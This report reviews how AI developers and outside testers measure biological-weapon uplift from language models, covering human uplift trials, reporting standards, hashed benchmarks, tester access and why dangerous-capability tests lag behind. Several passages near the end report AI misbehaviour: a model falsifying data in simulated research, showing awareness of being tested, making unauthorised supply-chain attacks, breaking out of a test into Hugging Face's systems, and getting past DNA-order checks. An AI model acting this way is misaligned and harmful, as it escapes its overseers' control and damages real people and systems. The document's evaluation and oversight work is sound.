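| RAND, 2024 | 45, in 15 teams | Attack plan | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 | Written questions | Mild gain, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8–10 in each group | Acquisition plan | 2.53 times the score |
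| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | Non-experts | Laboratory protocol on paper | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol |
| Computer-based tasks, 2026 | 57 | Eight sets of biology tasks | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Active Site, 2026 | 153 | Laboratory work | 0.79 times the completion rate |

The figures in the last column use different units, so they can't be ranked. The 4.7 from the UK institute's study, which CSIS cites, is an odds ratio. If 20% of the people with only the internet had written a feasible protocol, that ratio would mean about 54% of those with a model did. If 2% had, it would mean about 9% of those with a model did.

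The table also mixes models of different ages. The studies from 2024 used GPT-4 and its contemporaries, so their weak results may be due as much to those models as to the task of planning. The fairest comparison is among the last four studies, which all used models from about 2025. Of these, the three studies of written or computer-based work found large gains, but the laboratory trial did not.

One explanation is that a model can do most of a written task by itself. A participant who copies its answer gets the marks, but in a laboratory that participant still has to handle the cells. A written plan may also score well because it looks complete, even if it has a faulty step that would only be discovered in practical work.

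Much smaller laboratory studies do little to settle the question. Gupta and colleagues list one with five people in each group, whose results leaned towards the group with AI, and an Anthropic study of eight people, which found no evidence of uplift.

### Amazon's criteria: making a plan and improving one

Developers often refer to "significant" or "material" uplift in their frameworks without specifying how much that is. Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights, tried to define these terms before a trial begins. They tested their criteria on an unreleased model with 527 people, who planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks in fictional scenarios. This is probably the study that led Amazon to add radiological safeguards to Nova 2.0 Lite.

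Most participants had taken a relevant college course, but none had finished a degree in the subject. The researchers divided them into three groups:

- Group A planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second.
- Group B planned without the model for one day.
- Group C planned with the model for one day.

Comparing Group C with the first-day plans of Groups A and B shows whether the model helps people make a plan, which the researchers call generative uplift. Comparing Group A's two versions shows whether it helps people improve a plan, which they call revisionist uplift. The distinction matters because an attacker who has no idea where to begin needs different help from one whose plan has a mistake in it. In at least one subject, the two comparisons gave statistically significant results in opposite directions.

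Specialists who didn't know which plans had involved the model scored each stage for accuracy, completeness and chance of success. An improvement counts as material only if at least one measure shows a statistically significant gain of at least 10% of the scale (one point on a scale from 0 to 10) in both comparisons. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The chemical plans showed some improvement in the non-scientific side of an attack when people revised them, but none in the science. The biological plans showed the least uplift of the four types.

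Requiring both comparisons to show an improvement makes false alarms less likely but real improvements easier to miss. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time.

The second comparison is also flawed because Group B did not return on the second day, so nobody revised a plan without the model. People given four more hours would probably improve their plans anyway, and the trial can't separate that improvement from the model's contribution. A fourth group that revised its plans with only the internet would have solved this problem.

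Another of Amazon's criteria compares the specialists' estimates of success with the record of real plots. Of 42 past radiological plots, three led to the use of a weapon, so the threshold for that subject is 7%. The specialists gave the radiological plans a 23% chance of success. Chemical plots led to an attack much more often, so their threshold is 55%, and the specialists gave the chemical plans an 11% chance. Both sets of plans would have exceeded the radiological threshold and fallen below the chemical one. Past frequency is a questionable standard for deciding how much help is too much, especially for radiological weapons, where it rests on three cases.

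After Amazon added training and filters against radiological misuse, the model no longer exceeded the criteria. The safeguards worked on these participants, but the model may still have had the knowledge.

### The choice of comparison group

Most trials compare a model with the internet. Reflection AI instead compared its Beam model with Kimi K3, a model anyone could already download. It recruited 20 people without a scientific education, gave Beam to ten of them and Kimi K3 to the other ten, and asked them to write a laboratory plan for a dangerous pathogen in five hours. A specialist scored the plans against a rubric that left out several important items so that it would not itself be hazardous.

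The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi average would have been about 1.1.

The trial had no group without a model, so it can't establish Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model offers novices material uplift in biology. Most participants scored zero, which suggests that most novices would get little from either model in five hours. But the average is a poor guide to a danger that depends on a few unusually successful people, and one of ten participants made considerable progress. With so few participants, the true share of novices who could do the same might be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

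The comparison does answer the narrower question of whether publishing Beam would add to the danger from models already in circulation. Meta reasoned the same way about Code World Model, using test scores. The approach makes sense for a single release, because withholding Beam would not remove Kimi K3 from anyone's computer, but it is much weaker as a rule for a whole industry. If every new open model were 10% more helpful to an attacker than the last, each developer could truthfully report a small increase, but the help available would more than double after eight releases. Adding a comparison group with only internet access would reveal the cumulative change.

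A control group without AI is becoming harder to justify as an ordinary baseline. Search engines now include AI answers, which Active Site had to block, and in a few years such a group may not resemble any real attacker. Adding a second control group that uses existing AI models would show both what AI in general adds and what the new model adds beyond that, but it would require more participants.

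### The sceptics' case and the age of the evidence

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a paper led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, argued in late 2024 that the evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. Peppin and colleagues reviewed four studies of planning and access to information. One had no control group, and the RAND and OpenAI studies found no significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not give full details of its method. Gryphon Scientific had helped with three of the four studies, so the studies were less independent of one another than they seemed.

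Peppin and colleagues' deeper objection is that, after planning, an attacker still needs materials, equipment, practical skill and a way to release what they make. They found no study that connected better access to information with success at these later stages, so they recommend studying the whole chain of events and paying more attention to AI tools made specifically for biology than to general chatbots.

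The first part of this case is weaker now, because the trials of 2025 and 2026 found large improvements in written work. Even in 2024, the null results came from studies that could have missed moderate effects. Peppin and colleagues were right that nobody had demonstrated uplift, but they also said the evidence suggested that models did not meaningfully increase the risk, which small studies could not establish.

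The second part has held up much better. The best evidence for it is Active Site's trial, in which good plans and high test scores did not lead to finished laboratory work. Participants even had advantages a real attacker would lack, including a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials.

A trial can be out of date before its results are published. Luca Righetti, a senior researcher on the Active Site trial, notes in a post for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The results appeared six months after it ended. Participants used models including OpenAI's o3, which GPT-6.2 Astra has since far outscored on the Virology Capabilities Test. Nobody knows whether that improvement would help a novice in the lab, but a null result for o3 can't rule it out.

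Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the cheaper tests that developers run on every model between trials. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, which Righetti compares with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, the set of biology tests that includes ProtocolQA. Much of the cost is fixed, so adding a second model is relatively cheap. Staff time is scarcer than money, since the trial took four people more than a year.

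This plan assumes that a developer can strengthen a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. Reflection AI can't do that with Beam, because people have already downloaded it. The developer of an open model needs the evidence before release. Reflection AI says its laboratory trials are at an early stage and intended for more capable models.

Righetti also thinks trials may understate what models can do for people. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model work out what went wrong. But participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so simply encouraging more use might not change the result.

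### Who the model helps

A trial measures uplift only for the kind of people who took part. In a CSIS article, Musheno ties a model's danger to what its user already has. The article describes an attacker on a ladder below a gate, which stands for the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible. A model may lift everyone by the same few rungs, but that may be enough only for someone who is already near the gate.

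On this view, a null result for novices is weak evidence about specialists. Specialists can ask precise questions and recognise a wrong answer, which Active Site's participants often could not do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may also gain more than complete novices, and that experts in neighbouring fields could use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge. In OpenAI's 2024 study, specialists gained more accuracy than students, which is consistent with this view, although the difference could be due to chance.

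Amazon, by contrast, excluded people with more training. Gupta and colleagues reason that such people could already plan an attack without a model, and that safety frameworks are meant to assess whom a model newly enables. This is a fair reading of rules about novices, but it assumes that expertise in a subject is much the same as being ready to attack. A trained biologist may lack one skill that an attack requires, and a trial of novices would not show whether a model can supply it.

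There are far more novices than specialists, so even a small uplift could matter if many novices tried. A model could also help a few specialists a great deal without changing the result of any novice trial. Measuring the effect on specialists is harder. Righetti points out that expert teams are difficult to recruit, success in new research is harder to define than success with an established protocol, and such studies need closer oversight because the work itself could be dangerous.

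## Reporting results without revealing hazardous content

Outsiders can check a claim that a model is safe only if they know how the developer tested it. In biology and chemistry, a complete account of a test would include the questions, the model's best answers and the prompts that elicited them, any of which might help an attacker. But if the developer withholds all of this, the public has to take its word that the model is safe.

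In November 2026, OpenAI had two experts in pandemic science question a helpful-only version of GPT-6.2 Astra to see whether they could draw out sensitive, unpublished information about existing and new biological threats. The experts worked in a secure setting, and nobody outside the testing group received the details. OpenAI released only their overall verdict, that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation" and struggles to combine known concepts into new threats. In the system card passage that Turner quotes, OpenAI explains that publishing specific findings could draw attention to harmful ideas.

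### What one verdict can support

A reader can conclude that two specialists saw the model's answers without refusals and were not impressed by its ideas. Their judgement is useful because specialists are more likely than an automated marker to recognise a dangerous idea.

The verdict is much weaker evidence about the Critical level, which includes help given to an expert. The two specialists used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker with no specialised knowledge who is starting to look for ideas. An expert attacker would ask more precise questions and build on the answers.

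A reader also can't tell how thorough the exercise was. In the quoted passage, OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts or hours, explain what counted as a new threat, or compare the model with earlier ones. Publishing the number of attempts would not have helped an attacker, and that number alone greatly affects how much the result shows. If the experts judged 20 independent ideas and found none dangerous, the true rate of dangerous ideas could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. If they judged 500 and found none dangerous, the upper limit would be about 0.6%.

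A cautious developer might also publish reassuring verdicts and withhold alarming ones, because announcing that a model was good at inventing threats would advertise it to people who might misuse it. OpenAI would still have had to act on an alarming result under its own framework, and it did announce Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity. But a reader who sees only one favourable sentence from an internal report can't check how well it represents the rest.

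### What eight developers left out

In June 2025, Ho and Berg of the research group Epoch AI looked for such gaps by reviewing the biological tests of eight developers. They found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested for biological risk. Anthropic reported ten tests for Claude Opus 4, OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini, and Google DeepMind and Meta reported less. xAI has since begun to publish tests for biological risk.

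Automatically marked benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg could interpret most of these because descriptions with sample questions were public. They found that many of the remaining tests were described in too little detail for an outsider to tell what they measured.

A developer that withholds hazardous details can also withhold harmless ones, as Anthropic did when it reported its planning trial for Claude Opus 4. The company did not publish the rubric for marking the plans, from which an attacker might have learned what a good plan contains. But it also did not state the range of possible scores, even though the maximum would have revealed nothing about weapons. Without it, readers could not be sure that the company's upper threshold was reachable.

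Ho and Berg found other omissions, such as how developers had elicited the models' best performance and who had carried out the red-teaming. They accept that information hazards explain some of the secrecy but think these are unlikely to be "the full story". They also point out that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, since a worrying result brings delays and restrictions.

Ho and Berg could question Anthropic's thresholds because Anthropic had published them. The four silent companies had published none, so the fact that Anthropic drew the most criticism doesn't mean it was the most secretive. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its safeguards, because the available tests couldn't rule out the danger.

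### The STREAM standard

Two months later, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a common checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies, and arrived at 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a developer should state |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | 3 | The kind of attacker and ability in question; a sample question and answer |
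| Construction and marking | 9 | The number of questions; who wrote and checked the answer key |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version; which safeguards were switched on |
| Performance | 3 | The average score; its uncertainty; the number of runs |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human participants were and how they scored |
| Interpretation | 5 | Which results would have changed the conclusion |

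Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking, so no test has to meet all 28. A report earns one point for meeting a criterion fully and half a point for meeting a stated minimum. The developer's own report has to include the information, even if the benchmark's designers have published it elsewhere, so that readers can find all the evidence in one place.

Most of these items carry little or no hazard. An attacker gains nothing from learning that a test has 48 questions or that 12 scientists set the baseline. The sample question is riskier to publish, so McCaslin and colleagues allow a developer to black out the sensitive parts. Their invented example hides the organism and every step of the answer but still shows the kind of task and roughly how long each hidden part was. It also includes the question's difficulty, which is about average.

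If even that would reveal too much, the developer can withhold the information and still receive credit, as long as it gives the details to an independent party and publishes that party's statement. A government AI institute could, for example, confirm that it has read the questions and that they match the developer's description. The public then has to trust the institute, which is easier than trusting a company to vouch for its own product.

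The same exemption covers proprietary methods. This probably makes companies more willing to use the standard, but a report could receive full marks while withholding details for commercial reasons. STREAM also rates only the reporting, so a developer could score well by clearly describing a badly designed test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

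The first version of the standard covers benchmarks, not open-ended questioning by experts, so it does not apply to the GPT-6.2 exercise. The principle would still be useful there. OpenAI quoted the two experts who did the testing, but its rule against sharing details outside the testing group also prevented anyone else from checking the results.

### How published reports scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025. They counted how many of the applicable criteria a report met at least partly for each test. These were the best results for any test in each report:

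| Report | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

All three researchers had helped to write STREAM. The reports came out before it existed, so the developers could not have followed it. The researchers picked companies that disclosed more than most, and gave each one a chance to dispute the assessment. Two people independently assessed most of the tests, but some of the judgements were still subjective.

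The companies could improve their reports a good deal by copying one another. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were met, fully or partly, by at least one report. Only Google DeepMind gave margins of error for its virology scores, but it left out the human scores that the other two companies gave. Its chart showed only that Gemini 2.5 Pro had improved on earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores to the chart, the model was ahead of the specialists on three tests and possibly level with them on the other three, though part of its virology lead came from being tested in an easier format than the people were.

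The question format, which is safe to disclose, also affected OpenAI's virology result. The company reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct option per question, which suggested no progress. On SecureBio's recommended all-or-nothing version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI named the format it used but didn't warn readers that this easier version might be saturated.

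No report met the other seven criteria. None included a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete description of the results that would have led to a different conclusion. The need to withhold hazardous content could explain why the reports left out sample questions and some elicitation details, since detailed instructions for eliciting a model's full capabilities might also help an attacker. It does not explain well why they left out the results that would have changed their conclusions. OpenAI has since partly addressed this last omission by publishing its thresholds for GPT-6 Astra, but it did not publish a rule for combining them.

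### Publishing questions with hidden answers

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed protecting a sensitive test's answers the way websites protect passwords, which would let anyone run the test without seeing the answers. A hash function turns text into a code from which nobody can calculate the original text. A website stores only the code, and when a user types a password, the site hashes it and checks whether the two codes match.

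A hashmark is a benchmark that publishes its questions in plain text and its answers as codes. To mark a model's answer, a tester converts it into a code and compares that code with the published one. The people who compile the test can check its quality without seeing the answers, so nobody has to collect the dangerous answers in a single file. Several experts write questions, convert their own answers into codes and then attempt one another's questions. The compilers keep a question only if enough experts answered it and their codes agree.

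The first weakness is that answers must match exactly. Even a small change in the text produces an unrelated code, so "Mount Everest" and "Everest" would count as different answers. Bricman therefore recommends questions with a single unambiguous answer, such as a standard name. That restriction excludes most of what recent biological tests measure, including explanations of why an experiment failed.

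Guessing is a more serious problem, because anyone can convert a guess and check it. Bricman proposes making each conversion take around a minute on one core of an ordinary computer, and choosing obscure answers. This would not protect a multiple-choice test, because somebody could check all four options of a WMDP question in four minutes, and all 1,024 possible answers to the longest question on the Virology Capabilities Test in about 17 hours. Bricman acknowledges that a language model could also shorten the search by suggesting likely answers first, and that the protocol has no special defence against this. The protocol is meant only to make finding the answers take enough computation to put people off.

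The questions are also public. Even with the answer hidden, a reader can learn from a question about a dangerous subject what is worth investigating. OpenAI gave a similar reason for withholding its experts' findings. Finally, a hashmark can't show whether a model is concealing knowledge.

Bricman considered revealing only the total number of correct answers, but found no simple way to prevent people from working out the individual correct answers. SecureBio achieves something similar by keeping the answers private and reporting overall scores. Developers have to trust SecureBio to mark the test properly, but this approach lets it use long written answers and never publish the questions.

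### Reports by outside testers

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends openness by default, with different levels of detail for three audiences. The public would get enough to understand a result, trusted bodies such as government institutes would get more sensitive material under controls, and the developer would get everything it needed to fix a problem. A tester that can't release a dataset should describe how it built and checked the questions, and perhaps supply artificial examples.

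Outside testers have also begun to agree on rules for their own reports. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations according to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, has a standard called AEF-1. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) gives its full title as "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations" and dates the first version to December 2025.

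SecureBio, which helped write the standard, says it applies the standard by asking the developer for a version of the model without safeguards, stating publicly if its access was too limited to judge a risk, choosing its own methods, and writing its own conclusions. It says it accepts funding from companies for some assessments, but discloses this and never takes money that depends on the result.

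Before publication, the developer sees the report and can identify confidential business information for removal, but it can't remove a result for being unfavourable. SecureBio itself withholds hazardous material and says whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions. If the GPT-6.2 exercise had included such a statement, readers could at least have learned whether the missing findings were consistent with the published verdict.

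SecureBio also has a partly fixed standard for what counts as hazardous. It maintains BioTIER, a collection of biological requests sorted into harmless, dual-use and high-risk, and withholds material that falls among the requests a model should refuse. It also withholds material that specialists from universities, civil society or government advise it to leave out. Relying on a list drawn up in advance makes it harder for a tester to call a finding hazardous just because it is awkward.

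SecureBio's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows that such a document can include unfavorable results. Sol answered 99% of BioTIER's safe requests properly but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%. In the same summary, SecureBio reported that a helpful-only version of Sol had found a way past certain checks on orders for synthetic DNA. It indicated how serious the finding was by describing the approach as already known and inconvenient for an attacker, but gave no instructions for repeating it.

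Outside testers have limited independence because a tester who publishes harsh reports still needs the developer's cooperation to see the next model before release. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) supports outside assessments that confirm a developer's claims, but only "where appropriate", which leaves companies considerable discretion. Different testers' results can also be hard to compare. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a working group on this problem. The group intends to use only public information and general discussion, and to review each document for sensitive content before circulating it. Much of the information needed to compare results, such as the model's settings, tools and safeguards, need not involve dangerous biology.

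### What the Transparency Index measures

The best-known figure for declining openness is the fall in the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies were least open about training data, computing power, how people use the models and how the models affect society, subjects that have little to do with hazardous biology.

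The two averages are not directly comparable. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made several stricter. They also assessed a different set of companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. Only seven companies prepared their own reports, compared with 14 the year before. Part of the fall therefore comes from a harder test, but some of it is real. AI21 Labs, for instance, published its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

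Withholding hazardous detail could account for very little of the drop. On a generous reading, three of the indicators might require such detail: the code and prompts needed to repeat a developer's risk tests, the same materials for its safeguard tests, and its measures against model theft. If every company had earned all three points in 2024 and lost them in 2025, the average would have fallen by three points, not 18.

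A perfect score on the index would be undesirable for biological tests, because a developer must release the code and prompts to earn the point for repeatable risk tests, and so loses it by keeping dangerous questions private. Wan and colleagues had good reasons for this rule, since outsiders often can't repeat a test without such materials. But the index has no equivalent of STREAM's independent statement, so readers can't tell from the score alone whether a developer withheld material responsibly or because it was convenient.

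### Secrecy for the public's sake and for the company's

Withholding a detail protects the public if publishing it would help someone cause harm, which is clearly true of a model's most dangerous answers and many of the questions that produce them. A company also protects itself by withholding details that would help a competitor or expose weak testing. Many developers don't disclose how much computing power they used for training, which is mostly a commercial matter.

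A company may have both commercial and safety reasons to keep its best elicitation methods secret, since they could help competitors and attackers. Keeping test questions private also limits contamination, even when the questions are harmless. WMDP lost that protection when its designers published it, but OpenAI's newest biological tests have it because they use unpublished experimental data.

Commercial secrecy is sometimes justified, but it gives outsiders no good reason to trust a company's safety claims. McCaslin and colleagues point to the drug company Merck, which they say obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing the drug. An AI developer can hide an embarrassing result even more easily by calling it an information hazard, because outsiders can't check that claim without seeing the result.

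Developers could reduce the suspicion with little effort by giving a reason for each important omission and publishing whatever carries no hazard. That would include scores on a model's knowledge before safeguards as well as its compliance after them, as FAR.AI recommends. Someone outside the company has to review the details that remain secret. In the GPT-6.2 exercise, a government institute could have read the experts' full report and checked whether the published verdict summarized it fairly.

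Every additional reader increases the risk of a leak. More generally, according to UK AISI, the international network of government AI institutes considers it an open question what testers should share, because disclosing a method can make it easier for others to reproduce a worrying capability.

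## Why testing for dangerous capabilities falls behind

Secrecy explains why outsiders see few results from dangerous-capability tests, but not why there are so few good tests. Other explanations are that companies gain little from such tests, that they cost too much, that outsiders can't get proper access to the models, that models improve too quickly, and that tests that are no longer useful are hard to replace.

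### The "evals gap"

Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) warned that rigorous claims about safety could require more and better tests than anyone had built. Apollo, which tests models for AI companies and works with governments, thought that policymakers and companies overestimated the number of good tests and underestimated how long they take to develop. Its contacts in companies, universities and government institutes broadly agreed that existing tests could only spot-check a risk, though this was Apollo's impression from conversations, not a survey. Apollo also builds tests, so it has an interest in more spending on them.

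Apollo expected the gap to widen, since a more capable model can do more things that need testing. Each test also takes longer to build. A quiz was once enough, but testing a model that works as an agent requires a long task and the software tools to attempt it.

Early in 2025, the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy invited proposals for better tests, with typical grants of $200,000 to $5 million. It considered existing tests of risky abilities inadequate and the science behind them underdeveloped. It also predicted that tighter security would make it harder for outsiders to access models.

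In its call, Open Philanthropy mainly wanted tests of AI research, hacking, adaptation to hostile environments and abilities that could undermine human oversight. Biology was not a priority. Open Philanthropy reasoned that models would probably become good at AI research before other kinds of research, so skill in AI research could give early warning of skill in biology or weapons development. OpenAI's ratings of GPT-6 Astra give some reason to doubt this. The company treats Astra as High in biology but puts it below High in AI self-improvement. The High levels in the two areas are not equivalent, but a developer who relied on a High rating in self-improvement to warn of High capability in biology would have received no warning.

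### What sells a model

OpenAI listed scores on 40 tests when it announced Astra. Of these, 29 measured useful abilities such as coding, office work and science. Five measured hacking, and six measured whether the model behaves as its users intend. The four biology tests behind Astra's High rating appeared only in the system card.

The announcement also made it much easier to compare models on useful abilities than on behaviour. It gave at least one competitor's score on 23 of the 29 tests of useful ability, but on only one of the six tests of behaviour. OpenAI gave no scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable models on three tests of biology and medicinal chemistry because, it said, those models refused most of the questions. Anthropic's caution kept its models out of a comparison that scientists choosing a model might read.

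Public comparison sites also rank models mostly on reasoning, coding and mathematics. OpenAI published Astra's result on one such ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, even though three Claude models scored higher.

Hacking tests are an exception, probably because companies will pay for a model that finds flaws in their software before attackers do, whereas no customer chooses a model for its ability to help a novice with a pathogen. More broadly, Apollo argued that companies had little reason to pay for new tests because most commitments to test were voluntary.

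Apollo also feared that developers would challenge the tests, even in court, once the results began to delay valuable products. But in the best-documented decisions in biology, Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened safeguards when their results were inconclusive. OpenAI has also paid for several private biology tests and held a two-day meeting of 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders on threats and how to test for them. Weak incentives therefore explain the lack of shared, comparable results better than they explain the lack of tests.

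### What a test costs

WMDP cost about $55 a question. If Righetti's estimate of $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test is right, each of its 322 questions cost more than $1,200. Much of the difference probably comes from specialists' time. SecureBio needed dozens of specialists to write, review and take the test, and it discarded more than a third of the draft questions.

According to Apollo Research, building a good set of tests can take a small team months, while running it is often only about a tenth of the total effort. A funder who pays only for testing sessions will therefore get few new tests. Fixing mistakes adds to the work. Many of the 2,294 programming problems in SWE-bench, a capability benchmark, turned out to be unclear or impossible, and skilled engineers had to check problems by hand to produce a reliable version.

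Open-ended questioning also takes specialists' time, and the testers have to repeat it for each model. When SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5, three of its scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours talking with the model.

These sums are unlikely to deter a leading developer. OpenAI used an estimated 200,000 hours of chip time on one part of its automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would cost $400,000, as much as the whole Virology Capabilities Test. But developers can buy computing power more easily than they can hire virologists, and few people have the experience to write or review such questions.

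Cost is a bigger obstacle for independent testers. Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes a request to EquiStamp, a testing company, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test. The new version would use serious software flaws that nobody had made public. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a set of 20 would cost $1–2 million. EquiStamp would also have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. OpenAI has a private test of this kind with 22 challenges, all but one of which use previously unknown flaws. Astra solved ten of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one.

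UK AISI has released a free tool that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are already precise. This reduces the computing cost of running tests, but not the cost of writing the questions.

### Access on the developer's terms

SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. In that week it ran four knowledge tests at least ten times each, along with two sets of agent tasks and the conversations with its scientists. The week was enough to run existing tests but left little time to investigate surprises, such as the refusals that made the protein-design results inconclusive. SecureBio also did not systematically test whether a determined user could get round the safeguards.

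For Astra, OpenAI gave SecureBio a helpful-only version, which largely removes the problem of refusals. Other testers had less time. Apollo had three days to look for deception and sabotage, and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo did not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model, because the testing period was short and Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested. It did so in 41.1% of samples at one setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5.

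The UK AI Security Institute ran short of time and could not finish its tests of how well people can monitor Astra when the model works as an agent. On 28 September, 25 days after Astra's release, the institute published a new evaluation. It found that, in simulations, Astra made unauthorised attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model where they used to get weeks. Several testers often share one connection with a cap on use, which rules out large tests. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said these problems arise because companies grant access voluntarily: "you have to stay on their good side."

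Companies can also refuse access altogether. In September 2026, Anthropic did not let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). A year earlier, Anthropic had described giving government researchers models at several stages of development and had used their findings to improve its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that no company had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that Anthropic had not explained why it did so. The institute had recently reported serious misconduct by the previous model, Mythos 5, but there is no public evidence that this influenced the decision.

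Open Philanthropy's prediction about security also looks sound. After Mythos 5's misconduct, Anthropic paused some outside cybersecurity tests and tightened its controls. This was sensible, since the model had acted against real people and systems, but it left outsiders with fewer opportunities to test.

Poor access to a model weakens independent checks on its developer's claims, but it can't explain gaps in the developer's own testing, since the developer has the model throughout development.

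### How fast LAB-Bench was overtaken

LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on the part about correcting errors in laboratory protocols, close to the roughly 79% scored by specialists with internet access, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. Open Philanthropy, which had helped fund LAB-Bench through a 2023 call for proposals, was citing it by early 2025 as an example of a test that was already saturated or close to it.

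The protocol questions stayed useful for longer than this suggests. Two years after o1-preview scored 75% on the multiple-choice version, the far more capable Astra scored only 41% on OpenAI's open-ended version, ProtocolQA Open-Ended, before any adjustment for refusals. The multiple-choice format was therefore much of the reason the test became too easy in 2024. Rewriting the questions as open-ended problems extended their useful life with much less work than starting again, though someone then had to mark written answers and recruit scientists for a new baseline.

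Capability benchmarks also quickly become too easy. The best models scored less than 2% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath at its release, and Astra has since scored 97.6% on its hardest tier. Models matched people on GPQA in less than a year. Rapid progress shortens the useful life of both kinds of test, so it can't by itself explain why tests for dangerous capabilities lag behind. The difference depends on how easily somebody can write a replacement.

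### Renewing a test in cybersecurity and in biology

When OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench to avoid contamination, it used 20 serious flaws in a widely used web browser, all from June to August 2026. OpenAI reports these scores:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Original ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| June–August 2026 version | 5.5% | 39.0% |

A limit on the number of steps held back Sol's score on the new version, but even with fewer limits Sol reached only 11.5%, less than a third of Astra's score. Astra's drop from 100% to 39.0% doesn't measure how much contamination had helped it, because the original test gives credit for partial progress and the new one counts only attacks that fully succeed. Some of the new flaws may not allow a full attack. The new version still serves its purpose, because it distinguishes between the models and leaves room for later ones to score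 higher.

OpenAI could do this within months because software makers regularly disclose flaws. A computer can check whether an attack works, so nobody has to agree on an answer key. The information also becomes less dangerous as users install the fixes. During the new test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers.

Biology has no comparable supply of fresh test material. A single OpenAI test, on viral evolution, depended on a 30-day experiment. The experiments also have to be harmless, unpublished and relevant to the danger, and few are likely to meet all three conditions. If a biological test revealed hazardous information, nobody could issue a patch to make it safe.

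Cybersecurity tests can be more realistic than a biology quiz, but they carry risks that a quiz does not. In July 2026, the UK institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, most of them by Mythos 5. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. That month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for solutions to the test.

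Comparing cybersecurity with biology helps to separate the five explanations. Models have improved at least as fast at hacking as at biology, and outside testers depend on developers' goodwill in both fields, so neither speed nor access can explain why cybersecurity has better tests. The remaining differences are that customers want the skills cybersecurity tests measure and that new test material is much easier to find in cybersecurity. For severe biological risks, the difficulty of finding new material probably matters more than demand, because new tests would still require new experiments even if demand grew.

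### What has changed since 2024

Biology now has many of the tests that were missing when Apollo wrote, so the shortage of tests is a smaller problem there than it was.

Test results also have greater consequences now, as Apollo predicted. In November 2024, Apollo wrote that most models were not yet capable enough to trigger costly measures. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have both taken such measures because of results on biology tests.

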